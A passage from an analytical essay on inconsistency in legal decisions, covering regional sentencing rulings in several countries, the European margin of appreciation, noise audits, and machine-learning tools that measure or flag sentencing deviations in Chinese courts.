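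English courts once took a similar view. In 2005 the Court of Appeal found it difficult to accept that a local judge could not use local knowledge and needed evidence instead, according to a case note in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2005). The court was much stricter in *R v Bondzie* (2016). A young man had received four years and ten months' detention for supplying drugs, and the judge seemed to have raised the starting point because the offence was prevalent in the area. According to *Bondzie, Regina v*, a short report of the case, the court disapproved mainly because the guidelines for drug offences already account for the damage that dealing does to communities, so a judge who adds time for that damage counts it twice. Counsel's *R v Bondzie* reports that the court reduced the sentence to four years.

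The Sentencing Council's *A23 Prevalence* (2019) turns the ruling into conditions. A judge may not raise a sentence because of a personal view that there is "too much of this sort of thing" in the area. A responsible body or a senior police officer must supply evidence, and both sides must see it in time to answer it. The judge must then find that the harm in the locality is significantly higher than elsewhere, that the circumstances are exceptional, and that an increase is just and proportionate in the case. The offence's share of the Beauce's caseload would not meet these conditions on its own, because it does not show how the region compares with others.

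The judge must also say how much difference the evidence made. In a 2018 appeal about knife-point robberies, the trial judge had not done so, and the Court of Appeal found it easier to start afresh than to analyse her remarks, according to Crimeline's *Byrne [2018] EWCA Crim 2729*.

These conditions make longer sentences for high-crime areas rarer, but they don't resolve the objection of principle. The evidence may also be less neutral than it seems, since recorded crime depends partly on where the police look for it.

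In the United States, one judge gave unusually full reasons for increasing a sentence because of local conditions, and the appeal judges still disagreed about it. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Cavera* (2008) concerned Gerard Cavera, an army veteran in his seventies who had sold sixteen guns in Florida to buyers planning to take them to New York City. The advisory federal sentencing guidelines recommended twelve to eighteen months in prison. Judge Sifton warned the parties that he was considering more, referred them to articles on local variation in sentencing, and adjourned so that they could respond. He then imposed 24 months and published a detailed opinion.

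Sifton reasoned that guns do more harm in a large, crowded city, and that New York's strict gun laws create a bigger black market, so smugglers need a stronger deterrent. A federal statute directs judges to avoid "unwarranted" disparities between similar offenders. Sifton accepted that his approach would produce different sentences in different districts, but argued that these disparities were warranted because they reflected "objectively demonstrated, material differences" in the crimes' local effects.

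A panel of three appeal judges first ruled that a court could never rely on the characteristics of a community in this way. *Location, Location, Location* (2007) recounts that the panel later replaced its opinion but again rejected the sentence. The full court then upheld the sentence by ten votes to four. The Department of Justice's brief in *Cavera v. United States* explains that the majority relied only on deterrence because its members could not agree about population density. The deterrence argument is economic, since a sentence that deters people from earning $200 a gun may not deter them from earning $500.

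The majority also agreed with Sifton that "local mores" would not be a proper reason. A judge may consider that a crime does more harm in one place, but not that people there disapprove of it more. American law seems stricter here than the Canadian remarks about a community's temperament.

Judge Straub, dissenting, accepted that higher profits could justify a longer sentence, but thought the evidence of higher profits in New York was too thin. Judge Sotomayor agreed, and argued that the commission that writes the guidelines had deliberately chosen not to vary sentences by the guns' destination, which made it doubtful that Sifton could do so. She also thought a man living in Florida was a poor target for a sentence meant to deter crime in New York. The majority replied that Cavera knew where the guns were going. That makes his sentence easier to defend than Lacasse's, since Cavera chose to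 supply the New York market, while Lacasse merely lived in the Beauce.

### Australia: consistent principles and different numbers

Australian courts have considered using a percentage to make sentences consistent. In the High Court of Australia case *Hili v The Queen* (2010), Hili and Jones, two friends who ran a painting and carpentry business, had each evaded between A$360,000 and A$400,000 in tax. They claimed false expenses and got most of the money back through companies in Vanuatu, disguised as foreign loans. The trial judge sentenced each man to eighteen months, with release after seven. The prosecution appealed, and the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal doubled the terms to three years, with release after eighteen months. It said the norm was for federal offenders to serve 60 to 66 per cent of their sentence before release, but the sentences it imposed required only 50 per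 cent.

The High Court held that there was no such norm and should not be one. Federal law requires a sentence to be as severe as all the circumstances of the offence warrant, and a judge who starts from a percentage and then looks for special circumstances is working in the wrong order. The prosecution had defended its mathematical approach as a way to make sentences consistent. The court answered that "consistency in the application of the relevant legal principles" is what matters, and that this cannot be expressed in a table.

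The court also thought a table could not show whether past sentences were right or why judges chose them. But it accepted that past cases can serve as a yardstick, provided the judge considers all the circumstances and works out the principles that connect the cases.

The High Court nevertheless dismissed the men's appeals, relying heavily on comparison with other sentences. It found that only one or two of the many fraud cases the prosecution supplied were closely comparable. One offender who evaded about A$318,000 had received two and a half years, with release after fifteen months. A tax agent whose frauds totalled just under A$329,000 had received six years. Even allowing for differences between the cases, the court thought the gap was too large to explain without some misapplication of principle, though it could not identify the mistake in the trial judge's reasons.

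A difference in outcomes can be good evidence of a hidden error, as it was here, because the judges had chosen the comparison cases for their facts and then read them. But an earlier High Court decision, which *Hili* quotes, had warned that a sentence being "markedly different" from others is not enough on its own to justify changing it on appeal.

Consistency that nobody can measure may also be hard to enforce. The High Court gives the job of enforcing it to the appeal courts, which must follow one another's decisions on federal sentences unless convinced that they are plainly wrong. But appeal courts can correct an error only when somebody appeals, so if two judges give modestly different sentences and neither is appealed, nobody will check whether the judges applied the same principles.

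Five years later the court also ruled out regional customs in sentencing for federal crimes. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Special Bulletin 9* (2015) quotes three of the judges in *R v Pham*, who said that preferring one State's sentencing practices to those elsewhere is "contrary to principle" and unfair. Canada and Australia are both federations, and both *Lacasse* and *Pham* involved offences under national law. An Australian court could therefore treat a regional difference in sentences as a failure to apply one law equally, even where a Canadian appeal court might accept it as a response to local needs.

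### One plane crash and two supreme courts

Appeals work less well when the two courts that disagree have no higher court in common. In May 2001 a Turkish military plane carrying troops back from operations against the PKK, an armed Kurdish group, crashed, killing 34 servicemen. Turkish law gave a larger pension to the families of public employees who died as a result of terrorist acts. The ordinary administrative courts awarded it to fourteen families, including the parents of one of the two pilots, because the flight had been part of the fight against terrorism.

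The parents of the other pilot, Nejdet and Perihan Şahin, applied to the same Ankara court, but their case went to a different chamber, which decided that military pensions were a matter for the Supreme Military Administrative Court. That court refused the larger pension because the plane had crashed for unknown reasons and no terrorist had brought it down. The Şahins complained that they had been denied the fair hearing that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees.

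In *Nejdet Şahin and Perihan Şahin v. Turkey* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights first asked whether the Turkish courts' decisions conflicted. Decisions do not conflict if they differ because the facts of the disputes differ. Here the facts were the same and the courts had interpreted the same law in opposite ways, so their decisions did conflict.

In earlier cases the court had then asked three questions:

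1. Are there "profound and long-standing differences" in a supreme court's decisions?
2. Does national law provide machinery for resolving them?
3. Has anyone used that machinery, and with what effect?

The majority said that these questions could guide it but did not strictly apply. The questions came from disputes within a single branch of courts, where one supreme court could impose a common interpretation. Turkey had separate branches for ordinary administrative and military cases, each with its own supreme court.

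On the first question, the disagreement lasted for years, since the ordinary courts issued judgments for the families from 2002 to 2008. The answer to the second was mixed. Turkey's Jurisdiction Disputes Court could decide which branch should hear a case. But it could resolve a conflict between final judgments only when the conflict made it impossible to enforce a right, and two different families getting different pensions did not meet that condition.

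As for the third, the Jurisdiction Disputes Court had twice indicated that military pension cases belonged to the military court. But it had not labelled either ruling a "decision of principle", so neither was binding, and most chambers of the ordinary court kept hearing the families' claims.

The majority still found no violation, by ten votes to seven. It held that the right to a fair trial does not require a country to put one court above its supreme courts, and many European countries have no such court. Two courts with separate areas of authority can reach different but "rational and reasoned" conclusions on the same question. The two supreme courts could end the conflict themselves, by agreeing on how to read the law or by keeping to their own areas. The military court had acted within its jurisdiction and explained its decision using the facts and the law.

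The seven dissenters called this a "flagrant malfunctioning" of the Turkish system. They thought the mechanism for settling jurisdiction disputes existed only in theory. The Şahins had shown the military court the judgments in favour of other families, but the court neither mentioned those judgments nor explained how the Şahins' case was different. The dissenters wrote that justice may become "a lottery" if people's rights depend simply on which court hears their case.

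The dissenters seem to have the better argument about the military court's reasons. That court explained why it rejected the claim but not why the Şahins should get less than the other pilot's parents, which was their complaint. The majority's strongest point is about remedies, since ruling for the Şahins would have meant telling Turkey, and by implication many other countries, how to organise their courts.

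### The margin of appreciation

The Turkish government had argued that the organisation of its courts fell within its *margin of appreciation*, the room that the Strasbourg court leaves each country to decide how to meet its obligations under the Convention. The classic statement comes from *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a translation of a Danish book that gave schoolchildren frank advice about sex and other subjects. London magistrates fined him under obscenity law and ordered his copies destroyed. The book circulated freely in much of Europe, and a prosecution in Scotland failed.

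The court found no breach of Handyside's freedom of expression. It said that European countries shared no uniform conception of morals, and that national authorities were better placed to judge what protecting morals required because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries". Other authorities, including some within the United Kingdom, had not suppressed the book, but the court did not accept this as proof that the London courts were wrong. It also said that the national margin of appreciation was subject to European supervision, and it kept the power to give the final ruling.

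Later cases made the margin wider or narrower depending on the right at stake and on how far European countries agree. In *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979), the court gave the United Kingdom less room to ban a newspaper article about the drug thalidomide, because it thought protecting the authority of the courts was a more objective aim than protecting morals.

In *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), the government cited Northern Ireland's moral climate to defend a law that still made sex between men a crime there after England and Wales had legalised it. The court accepted that this climate was relevant, but held that it could not justify criminalising such an intimate part of a person's private life. But in *A, B and C v Ireland* (2010), the court allowed Ireland to keep much stricter abortion laws than most of Europe because of the acute moral sensitivity of the subject. The Convention's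 preamble has explicitly mentioned the margin of appreciation since 2021.

Critics find this hard to predict. The British barrister Anthony Lester complained in 1998 that the concept had become "as slippery and elusive as an eel", and that the court used it as a substitute for legal analysis. A year later the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti objected to deference where a majority restricts the rights of a minority. The usual argument for trusting national authorities is that their own citizens can hold them to account, but a minority that keeps losing votes cannot hold them to account. His objection fits *Dudgeon* well, since the government defended the ban by invoking the morality of the people who wanted it.

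Leonard Hoffmann, a retired British law lord, made the opposite complaint in 2009, that the court left countries too little room and behaved as if it were laying down a federal law of Europe.

George Letsas argued in 2006 that the European Court of Human Rights uses the phrase "margin of appreciation" for two ideas. Sometimes it means that the right itself allows what the state did, and sometimes that an international court should hold back, whether or not the state was right. Only the first gives a reason to call the national decision legitimate. The difference between London and Copenhagen was legitimate variation if the London magistrates were within their rights to ban the book, but it might still have been arbitrary if the judges in Strasbourg merely thought themselves badly placed to decide.

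### What a database of outcomes leaves out

Although these tests vary, they examine whether somebody with authority allowed the difference, whether the decision-maker gave reasons for it, and whether another body can review it. None of these features guarantees a good decision. A legislature can authorise an unjust rule, for example. But a court can check them without deciding which outcome was best.

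A database that holds only outcomes records none of them directly. It may include the court, so a designer who knows the law can add some information about authority by hand, for example by loading China's provincial theft thresholds. That works for rules with clear borders, but it would not have settled *Cavera*, where the judges disagreed about whether the sentencing commission had left the choice open.

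The designer could add reasons by including the full text of each judgment. This would let a tool find cases in which a judge cited local conditions without evidence, but it would not supply reasons that a judge left out, as happened in the robbery case.

A database can include the results of appeals, but only if somebody links them to the original decisions. An appeal cut Lacasse's sentence from six and a half years to four, and the Supreme Court then restored the original sentence. A tool that recorded only the first appeal would compare later drivers with a sentence that the Supreme Court had set aside. The absence of an appeal may mean that everyone accepted the decision, that nobody could afford to challenge it, or that no higher court existed.

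The Turkish pension cases would probably mislead such a tool even if every outcome in its data were correct. It would find fourteen families who got the larger pension and a few who did not, and would flag the military court's refusals as anomalous. But according to the Jurisdiction Disputes Court, the military court was the court with authority to decide.

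## How do people and software measure inconsistency?

People noticed the conflict between the Turkish courts because both had ruled on the same plane crash. Usually only one judge decides a case, so nobody learns how another would have decided it. A *noise audit* gives many decision-makers the same case files and compares their answers. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend such audits in *Noise* (2021), where they define *noise* as unwanted variability in judgments of the same case.

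In an audit, all the judges read the same file, so an unrecorded difference between cases cannot explain why they disagree. If they also apply the same law, a local rule cannot explain it either. The remaining explanations are that the judges weighed the same factors differently, as the law permits, or that the difference is arbitrary.

### What 208 judges did with 16 cases

In a 1981 study, Kevin Clancy and colleagues asked 208 US federal judges to sentence the offenders in 16 invented cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three. In one fraud case the average prison term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. In another the average was 1.1 years and the longest was 15. Kahneman and his co-authors report that the average sentence was seven years, and that two judges picked at random would differ by an average of 3.8 years on the same case.

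The study is old, from a time when federal judges had no sentencing guidelines. The judges in it read short summaries and never saw a defendant. Kahneman and his co-authors think judges' sentences differ even more in real courts, because judges there take in many irrelevant details. That is plausible, but real judges also hear lawyers argue about the right sentence, which might make their sentences more similar.

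*Noise* uses two formulas to break such disagreements down. Suppose the right sentence for a burglary is six months, and three judges give five, eight and eleven. Their errors are −1, 2 and 5 months. The average error is the *bias*, which here is two months. The noise is the standard deviation of the three sentences, a measure of how far they typically fall from their own average of eight, and it comes to about 2.4 months. To get the *mean squared error*, we square each error and take the average, which gives (1 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 10. The formula is:

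mean squared error = bias² + noise²

In the example, 10 = 4 + 6. The formula always holds because each judge's error is the shared bias plus that judge's difference from the average. Those differences sum to zero, so the cross terms cancel when we square the errors and average them.

The other formula divides up the noise in a whole court system. Suppose two judges each sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster, with these results in months:

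| | Burglar | Fraudster | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Judge 2 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Case average | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Judge 1 is harsher overall, by one month more than the average judge. Differences of this kind make up *level noise*. But Judge 1 is much harder on the burglar and actually easier on the fraudster. *Pattern noise* is the disagreement that remains once we allow for each judge's general severity. The formula is:

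system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The burglar's two sentences are each three months from their average, and the fraudster's two are each one month from theirs. System noise squared is therefore the average of 9 and 1, which is 5. Level noise squared is 1, which leaves 4 for pattern noise squared.

In the 1981 study, level noise and pattern noise were each about 2.4 years, and system noise was 3.4 years. Even if all the judges had been equally severe on average, they would still have disagreed a good deal about particular offenders.

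Some pattern noise is stable, as when a judge always takes burglary more seriously than fraud. The rest, which *Noise* calls *occasion noise*, comes from things like tiredness or mood, and measuring it requires showing the same judge the same case twice. Occasion noise is nearly always arbitrary, but a stable pattern may come from either prejudice or a considered view about deterrence that the law permits, and the formula gives the same number for both.

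### Is the average judge right?

Kahneman and his co-authors argue that a noise audit doesn't need the judges' average to be correct. If all 208 judges were too harsh, their average would be too harsh as well, but the audit would still show how much they disagreed. Similarly, someone who looks at the back of a shooting target can see how widely the shots are scattered without knowing where the bullseye is. Bias and noise are separate terms in the error formula, so reducing the noise reduces the total error by the same amount whatever the bias is. If all three judges in the burglary example had given eight months, the mean squared error would have fallen from 10 to 4, although eight months would still have been wrong.

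This answers the objection as far as measurement goes, but the burglar whose judge had given him five months, which was only one month out, would now serve eight. The overall error still falls because the burglar who had been serving eleven months gains more than the first burglar loses. The formula also treats a sentence three months too long as no worse than one three months too short, which many people would dispute.

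A more serious difficulty is that the error formula requires a right answer. If the law permits any sentence from five to eleven months, none of the three judges made an error, but the noise is still 2.4 months. Kahneman and his co-authors accept that people expect some disagreement in matters of judgment, within limits. They would also say that nobody's time in prison should depend on which judge they are randomly assigned. An audit can measure the spread in sentences, but how much of that spread is "unwanted" is a legal and moral question.

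### Working from court records

Judges are also hard to recruit for audits because they tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent, according to *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025). Most researchers therefore work with records of real cases, where, unlike in an audit, unrecorded differences between cases can affect the results.

The traditional method is regression, which estimates how much each recorded fact adds to or subtracts from a sentence. Peng (2021) used it in *量刑指导意见的司法实践与重构*, a study of how Chinese courts apply sentencing guidelines. Peng read 999 theft judgments from 2015 by the district courts of Guangzhou and recorded the amount stolen, the number of thefts, previous convictions, confessions and similar circumstances. Together these explained about 54 per cent of the variation in prison terms, and the amount stolen alone explained 36 per cent. It made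 no significant difference whether the defendant was a migrant, had a lawyer or appeared in a richer district.

Other researchers have found that things that should not matter have more influence. *量刑确定性的实证研究* (Hu, Ma and Zhao, 2023), which also concerns theft, found that sentences broadly followed the law, but that the defendant's status and the judge's background had significant effects. Peng's model included nothing about the judges, so the two results are compatible.

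Some of the unexplained 46 per cent of sentencing variation in Guangzhou is probably arbitrary. Judges told Peng that they often settle on a sentence by recalling similar cases and then work backwards through the guidelines to reach it, so a judge's memory and mood can affect the result. Peng thinks a defendant may get a sentence several months longer or shorter just because of which judge took the case. But the 46 per cent also reflects relevant facts that the judgments did not mention. Chinese theft law also has sharp steps, where one more yuan can move a thief into a higher sentencing band, so a regression that fits a smooth curve would leave some variation unexplained even if every judge followed the steps exactly.

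### Seven virtual judges

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, tried to run something like a noise audit without any judges. Ideally, they write, judges from each region would decide the same set of cases independently. Since that is unrealistic, they trained software to stand in for the judges. Their measure, the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient, works as follows:

1. Sort past cases by region, and train a separate model on each region's cases to predict the prison term from a description of the facts. Each model is a "virtual judge" that has learned its own region's habits.
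2. Hold back some cases from every region, and have all the virtual judges predict a sentence for each one.
3. Standardise the predictions. Subtract the average of the real sentences in that group of test cases, then divide by the standard deviation of those sentences.
4. For each case, take the standard deviation of the standardised predictions. The coefficient is the average of these figures over all the test cases.

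Suppose three virtual judges predict six, eight and ten months for the theft of a phone, and real sentences in that group average eight months with a standard deviation of four. The standardised predictions are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and their standard deviation is about 0.41, where zero would mean that the virtual judges agreed.

Wang and colleagues took their cases from a public collection of 2.6 million Chinese criminal judgments and compared seven provincial-level regions. To check whether the disagreement was due to region, they also took cases from a single region, split them at random into seven groups and trained a virtual judge on each group. They did this for five offences, including "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order crime.

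| Offence | Seven regions | One region, split at random |
|---|---|---|
| Picking quarrels | 0.698 | 0.145 |
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 |

The right-hand column matters most for interpreting the rest. Random groups from one region share the same judges and local rules, so seven perfect virtual judges would agree almost completely. The actual models disagree because each learned from a different sample and makes its own errors. For theft, this error alone produces a score of 0.262.

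If model error and regional differences are independent, their squares add, as in the noise formulas. Model error then accounts for about half of the squared score for theft, and the regional part of the score is roughly 0.27. For traffic offences, model error accounts for only about 5 per cent of the squared score. The evidence that regions sentence differently is therefore strong for traffic offences and much weaker for theft.

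In a simulation in the same paper, Wang and colleagues made seven groups out of the same theft cases and altered the sentences by known amounts. When they left the sentences identical, the true coefficient was zero, but the virtual judges still produced a score of 0.325. When they made the harshest group's sentences 50 per cent longer on average than the most lenient group's, the score rose only to 0.334, well within the normal variation between runs. For theft, this measure could easily miss a region whose sentences are on average 50 per cent longer than another's.

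Wang and colleagues conclude that model error has little impact, because the score and the true inconsistency correlated above 0.94 across all their simulations. But the simulations included enormous differences between groups, which any reasonable measure would pick up, so the high correlation doesn't show that the score can detect small or moderate differences.

The finding that men and women receive more consistent treatment than different regions do also looks less secure than it first appears. It rests on a low gender score for theft, 0.220, but that score compares only two virtual judges, while the regional score compares seven, and two predictions will usually have a smaller standard deviation than seven. In the simulation, two groups with identical sentences scored 0.200, so the regional and gender scores are not on the same scale.

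The other finding is that courts sentence serious crimes more consistently than minor ones, though this may partly reflect the standardisation. A two-month disagreement would count as 0.67 for a minor offence if real sentences had a standard deviation of three months, but only 0.07 for a serious offence with a standard deviation of thirty months.

### Removing bias from a model

Wang and colleagues then tested ways to "de-bias" the virtual judges. In the most successful one, they first used cases from all seven regions to train the part of the model that reads the facts. They then kept that part unchanged and trained only a small final layer on each region's cases. The theft score fell from 0.376 to 0.056.

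The method must have removed a lot of model error as well as regional bias, because 0.056 is far below even the 0.262 that came from a single region. This is unsurprising, since seven virtual judges that share most of their components will make most of the same mistakes. The sentences given by real judges in the seven regions did not change.

Sharing did make the predictions more accurate, reducing the average error on theft from 6.7 months to 5.2, probably because the shared part had learned from seven times as many cases. Another method trained the model to remove information about which region a case came from. That cut the score to 0.128 but raised the average error to 7.4 months. Wang and colleagues explain that removing regional features makes predictions worse when real sentences differ between regions. They still recommend that courts use such models only after their inconsistency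 has been reduced, while keeping them reasonably accurate. If some of the regional differences are lawful, a model that leaves them out will give judges in some regions the wrong advice.

### What Chinese law lets provinces decide

Wang and colleagues assume that criminal judgments should be uniform across China. For theft, the law itself provides otherwise. The national interpretation of 2013 gives three ranges for the value of stolen goods:

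- a "large" amount starts somewhere from 1,000 to 3,000 yuan
- a "huge" amount starts somewhere from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan
- an "especially huge" amount starts somewhere from 300,000 to 500,000 yuan

Each province's high court and procuratorate choose figures within these ranges to suit the local economy and public order, and the national authorities approve them. The figures Xinhua reported in 2013 were the bottom of each range. Guangzhou, a rich city, uses the top of each, according to Peng. Hao and Ma's figure of 1,000 yuan for Henan comes from a 2010 provincial rule, so Henan may have replaced it after the national interpretation appeared. Their figure of 2,000 yuan for Jilin dates from August 2013.

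These thresholds can change a sentence greatly. Suppose a man steals 60,000 yuan. In Guangzhou the amount counts as "large", and the guidelines that Peng describes add three to six months for every 15,000 yuan above the threshold. With the usual starting point of six months, he would face roughly 17 to 29 months before the court considered other factors. In a province that set the threshold for "huge" amounts at 30,000 yuan, the range would start at three years. Virtual judges trained on cases from the two places would therefore give very different sentences, even if both had learned the law correctly.

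The opening example in Wang and colleagues' paper may be a milder instance. Alice and Bob each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan, and Alice got six months in Region A while Bob got nine in Region G. If the threshold for a criminal sentence was 3,000 yuan in Region A and 1,000 in Region G, Alice only just met it, while Bob stole four times the minimum. The summaries also omit whether either had a record or had confessed.

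Wang and colleagues withheld the names of the regions, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the theft score comes from lawful differences in thresholds. The score barely changed between 2013–2015 and 2016–2018, which fixed thresholds and persistent local habits would explain equally well. Theft thresholds cannot explain the higher score for traffic offences, though other local rules might. A fairer test would compare only regions with the same thresholds, or express the amount stolen in each case as a multiple of the local threshold, and then measure the remaining disagreement.

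Local rules exist for other crimes too, and software can look them up. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, gave a language model access to 200 provincial and city guideline documents, along with statutes, legal books and past judgments. In one case, a man in Hunan had defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. National law prescribes three to ten years for a "huge" fraud and at most three for a "large" one. An older system used the national statute and past cases, missed the local rule, and recommended one to two years. The new system retrieved Hunan's rule, which counts 50,000 yuan as huge, and predicted three years, which was the actual sentence.

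The system was not a good predictor overall, even when it looked up the rules. On the larger of two datasets, it picked the right one of ten sentence bands in only 46 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues used a fairly small language model, so a larger one may do better. But if people used such predictions as the standard for judges, a difference between the judge and the system would often be the system's error.

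### Two provinces and one alert

Which judges receive a deviation alert also depends on the comparison group. Suppose sentences for a certain theft average six months in province A and ten in province B because the provinces have lawfully set different standards. In each province, sentences follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of two months. The provinces have equal numbers of cases, so the national average is eight months.

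A national tool flags any draft sentence more than three months from eight months, meaning below five or above eleven. In province A, five months is only half a standard deviation below the local average, and about 31 per cent of sentences fall outside the limits. A local tool that allowed three months either side of A's own average would flag anything below three or above nine, which is about 13 per cent of A's sentences.

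The national tool also flags the wrong sentences. A sentence of 4.5 months is ordinary in province A, but it triggers the national alert. A ten-month sentence is two standard deviations above A's average, and only about one in 44 sentences there is at least that long, but the tool doesn't flag it because it is close to the national average. Nearly all of A's alerts are for sentences that look too short, and nearly all of B's are for sentences that look too long. If judges respond to the alerts, sentences in both provinces will drift towards eight months, a standard neither has chosen.

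All this assumes that the provinces had the authority to differ. If they did not, the four-month gap is itself the problem, and a tool that compared each province only with itself would miss it. Suppose A's average of six months is right for both provinces, and judges throughout B add four months because most thieves there are migrants whom the judges distrust. A local tool treats ten months as normal in B, so when one judge there ignores the prejudice and gives six months, the tool flags her sentence and lets her colleagues' sentences through.

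A designer could use both comparisons. Alerts to individual judges could rely on the local group, while a national body checked whether any rule authorised the gap between provincial averages. This depends on somebody having the power and the will to check. If a national court found the gap in B unlawful, it would also have to correct the local average, or the tool would keep warning judges who followed the ruling.

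Narrower groups also make the average less reliable, because they contain fewer cases. If sentences have a standard deviation of two months, the average of 100 past sentences will typically be within about 0.2 months of the true local average, but an average of four could easily be off by a month. A designer who restricts the group to one town, one kind of theft and one type of criminal record may be comparing a judge with an average that is largely due to chance.

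Some cases do not clearly belong to any local group. Hao and Ma describe a man named Li who stole 700 yuan in Henan, fled, and stole 800 in Jilin, where the police caught him. Lawyers dispute whether courts may add two small thefts together. If courts may, Li's total of 1,500 yuan met the Henan threshold that Hao and Ma cite but not Jilin's. Hao and Ma would apply the rule of the place of arrest, partly because it saves investigators work. A tool would also need a rule for choosing Li's comparison group, and whoever wrote that rule would be settling a legal question.

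### Modelling individual judges

The smallest comparison group is a single judge's own past decisions. Zambrano studied 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts, from 2007 to 2017, on where children should live after their parents separate. French law suits such a study because it leaves much of the weighing to judges. It lists considerations such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities but does not rank them. Minnesota, by contrast, requires judges to make detailed findings on each of twelve factors.

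Zambrano trained each *specialist* model on one judge's rulings and a *generalist* model on the rulings of many judges. The specialists consistently did better, even though the generalist learned from 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The best specialist reached an F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy, of 92.85 per cent, compared with 82.63 for the generalist. If only the facts and the law mattered, the generalist should have done at least as well. The specialists did badly on other judges' cases, so each had evidently learned something particular to its own judge.

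Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism, the view that outcomes depend on who is judging as well as on the law. The result suggests that the judges had stable patterns, since a model could not learn to predict passing moods from the facts of a case. But some of the patterns a specialist model learns may come from the judge's court. The Pau court ordered shared residence in about 20 per cent of rulings and the Douai court in about 7 per cent, and a model trained on a judge in Pau would pick up any local habit or difference in families behind that higher rate. French appeal courts also normally sit in panels of three, so a pattern attributed to one judge may partly come from her colleagues. A high score can also mean only that a judge is easy to predict. Overall, 67 per cent of the rulings placed the child with the mother, and a model of a judge who nearly always did so would score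 well without learning much about how she weighs different factors.

Even a pattern that really comes from the judge could be legitimate. French law leaves a judge free to give great weight to keeping a child in the same school, but not to assume that fathers cannot look after small children. A model might predict both judges' decisions equally well. To tell the two patterns apart, someone would have to read the judges' reasons, or change only the parent's sex in a case file and see whether the decision changed.

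Since 2019, French law has restricted this kind of research by forbidding anyone to reuse judges' identities to evaluate, compare or predict their professional behaviour. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law. The ban protects judges from lawyers who would shop for a favourable court and from governments that might punish independent judges. It also makes it harder for a parent to find out whether the judge in her case has a settled prejudice.

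An alert based on a judge's own record would detect only departures from that record. If Judge Oakes usually sends pharmacy burglars to prison and then gives one a treatment order, the alert could prompt him to check whether he had a reason. It would not flag a judge who had always been harsher with migrants, because those harsh sentences would match the judge's record.

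## What happened when courts adopted deviation alerts?

China is the best place to study the effects of deviation alerts, because several of its courts have built them into the software judges use to handle cases. The alerts are part of the "smart courts" policy, which since 2016 has moved much of the judicial process, from filing a claim to archiving the judgment, onto digital platforms.

### From draft judgment to explanation

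A judge in Jiangsu province who is about to sentence a thief to fourteen months in prison may first have to search for similar cases. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020) summarises the national rules, which took effect in July 2020. They require a search when the law on a point is unclear, when a court president or division head asks for one, or when someone proposes sending the case to a meeting of senior judges. A past case counts as similar if its basic facts, main points of dispute or legal issues resemble those of the new one.

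The judge searches for similar cases in a set order, starting with the Guiding Cases that the Supreme People's Court publishes for lower courts, followed by that court's other model cases and judgments. Next come cases from her province's high court, and finally the judgments of the court directly above hers and of her own court. She can stop at the first level where she finds a similar case. The rules require her to refer to a Guiding Case, but she may consider or ignore the others.

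Everything on this list comes from the judge's own province, except the Supreme People's Court's cases. In *司法正义的区差规律*, a study of regional differences in sentencing, Jiang and Sun (2024) infer that the Supreme People's Court accepts that such differences exist. A provincial list also makes sense because China's theft thresholds vary by province, and a Jiangsu judge has no reason to copy sentences from a province with different thresholds. But a judge who stops at the first match may see only one past case, which isn't enough to show how widely sentences vary.

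Jiangsu's high court has a platform that reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates a "deviance ratio" between the prediction and the actual sentence, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). If the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, the platform issues a warning. Suppose the ratio is the gap divided by the prediction, and the threshold is 30 per cent. If the platform predicts ten months for the thief, the judge's sentence of fourteen months is 40 per cent higher and triggers a warning. If it predicts ten years for a robber and a colleague imposes twelve and a half, the gap is only 25 per cent and there is no warning, even though the robber's sentence is thirty months above the prediction and the thief's is four.

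Yang Wanming, a vice-president of the Supreme People's Court, reported that one such system's warnings were more than 90 per cent accurate in a test (*Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*, 2021). He did not explain what counted as accurate. If the software only had to find drafts that differed from its own predictions, it could do so by arithmetic alone. If the figure means that those drafts were wrong, somebody must have decided what the right sentences were.

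The software's predictions depend on its training data. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of how AI could detect unusual criminal sentences, used 460,486 judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges. Its models predicted the sentence in each case from the court's written findings and opinion. Judges normally write those passages to support a sentence they have already chosen, so a model may learn how judges justify sentences as well as which facts lead to them.

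A warning may prevent a Jiangsu judge from proceeding as planned. Luo reports that judges must first justify deviations to their court's leaders, and that some platforms automatically propose a correction. Yang described a similar procedure for similar-case searches. The judge can decide the case directly if the draft matches the earlier cases, but a draft that differs significantly goes to the court's adjudication committee, a body of senior judges. Following the earlier cases is therefore less work, even for a judge who is sure of her reasons for departing from them.

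She also has little say in which cases the software treats as similar. The national definition could cover almost any two thefts, so court authorities often decide which facts count and by how much. In Shanghai, more than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised the technology company iFlyTek on the legal standards for its "206 System", which assists with criminal cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice mentions no defence lawyers among these advisers.

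### The official case for uniformity

Yang described applying the law equally and uniformly as a basic duty of the courts, and said that China, as large as it is, has worked at this since the Han dynasty. In its 2023 work report, quoted by Jiang and Sun, the Supreme People's Court promised to keep differences between regions, between industries, and between town and country from diminishing justice. Jiahui Shi, a legal scholar, calls the disparities between judges and regions a "chronic and stubborn disease".

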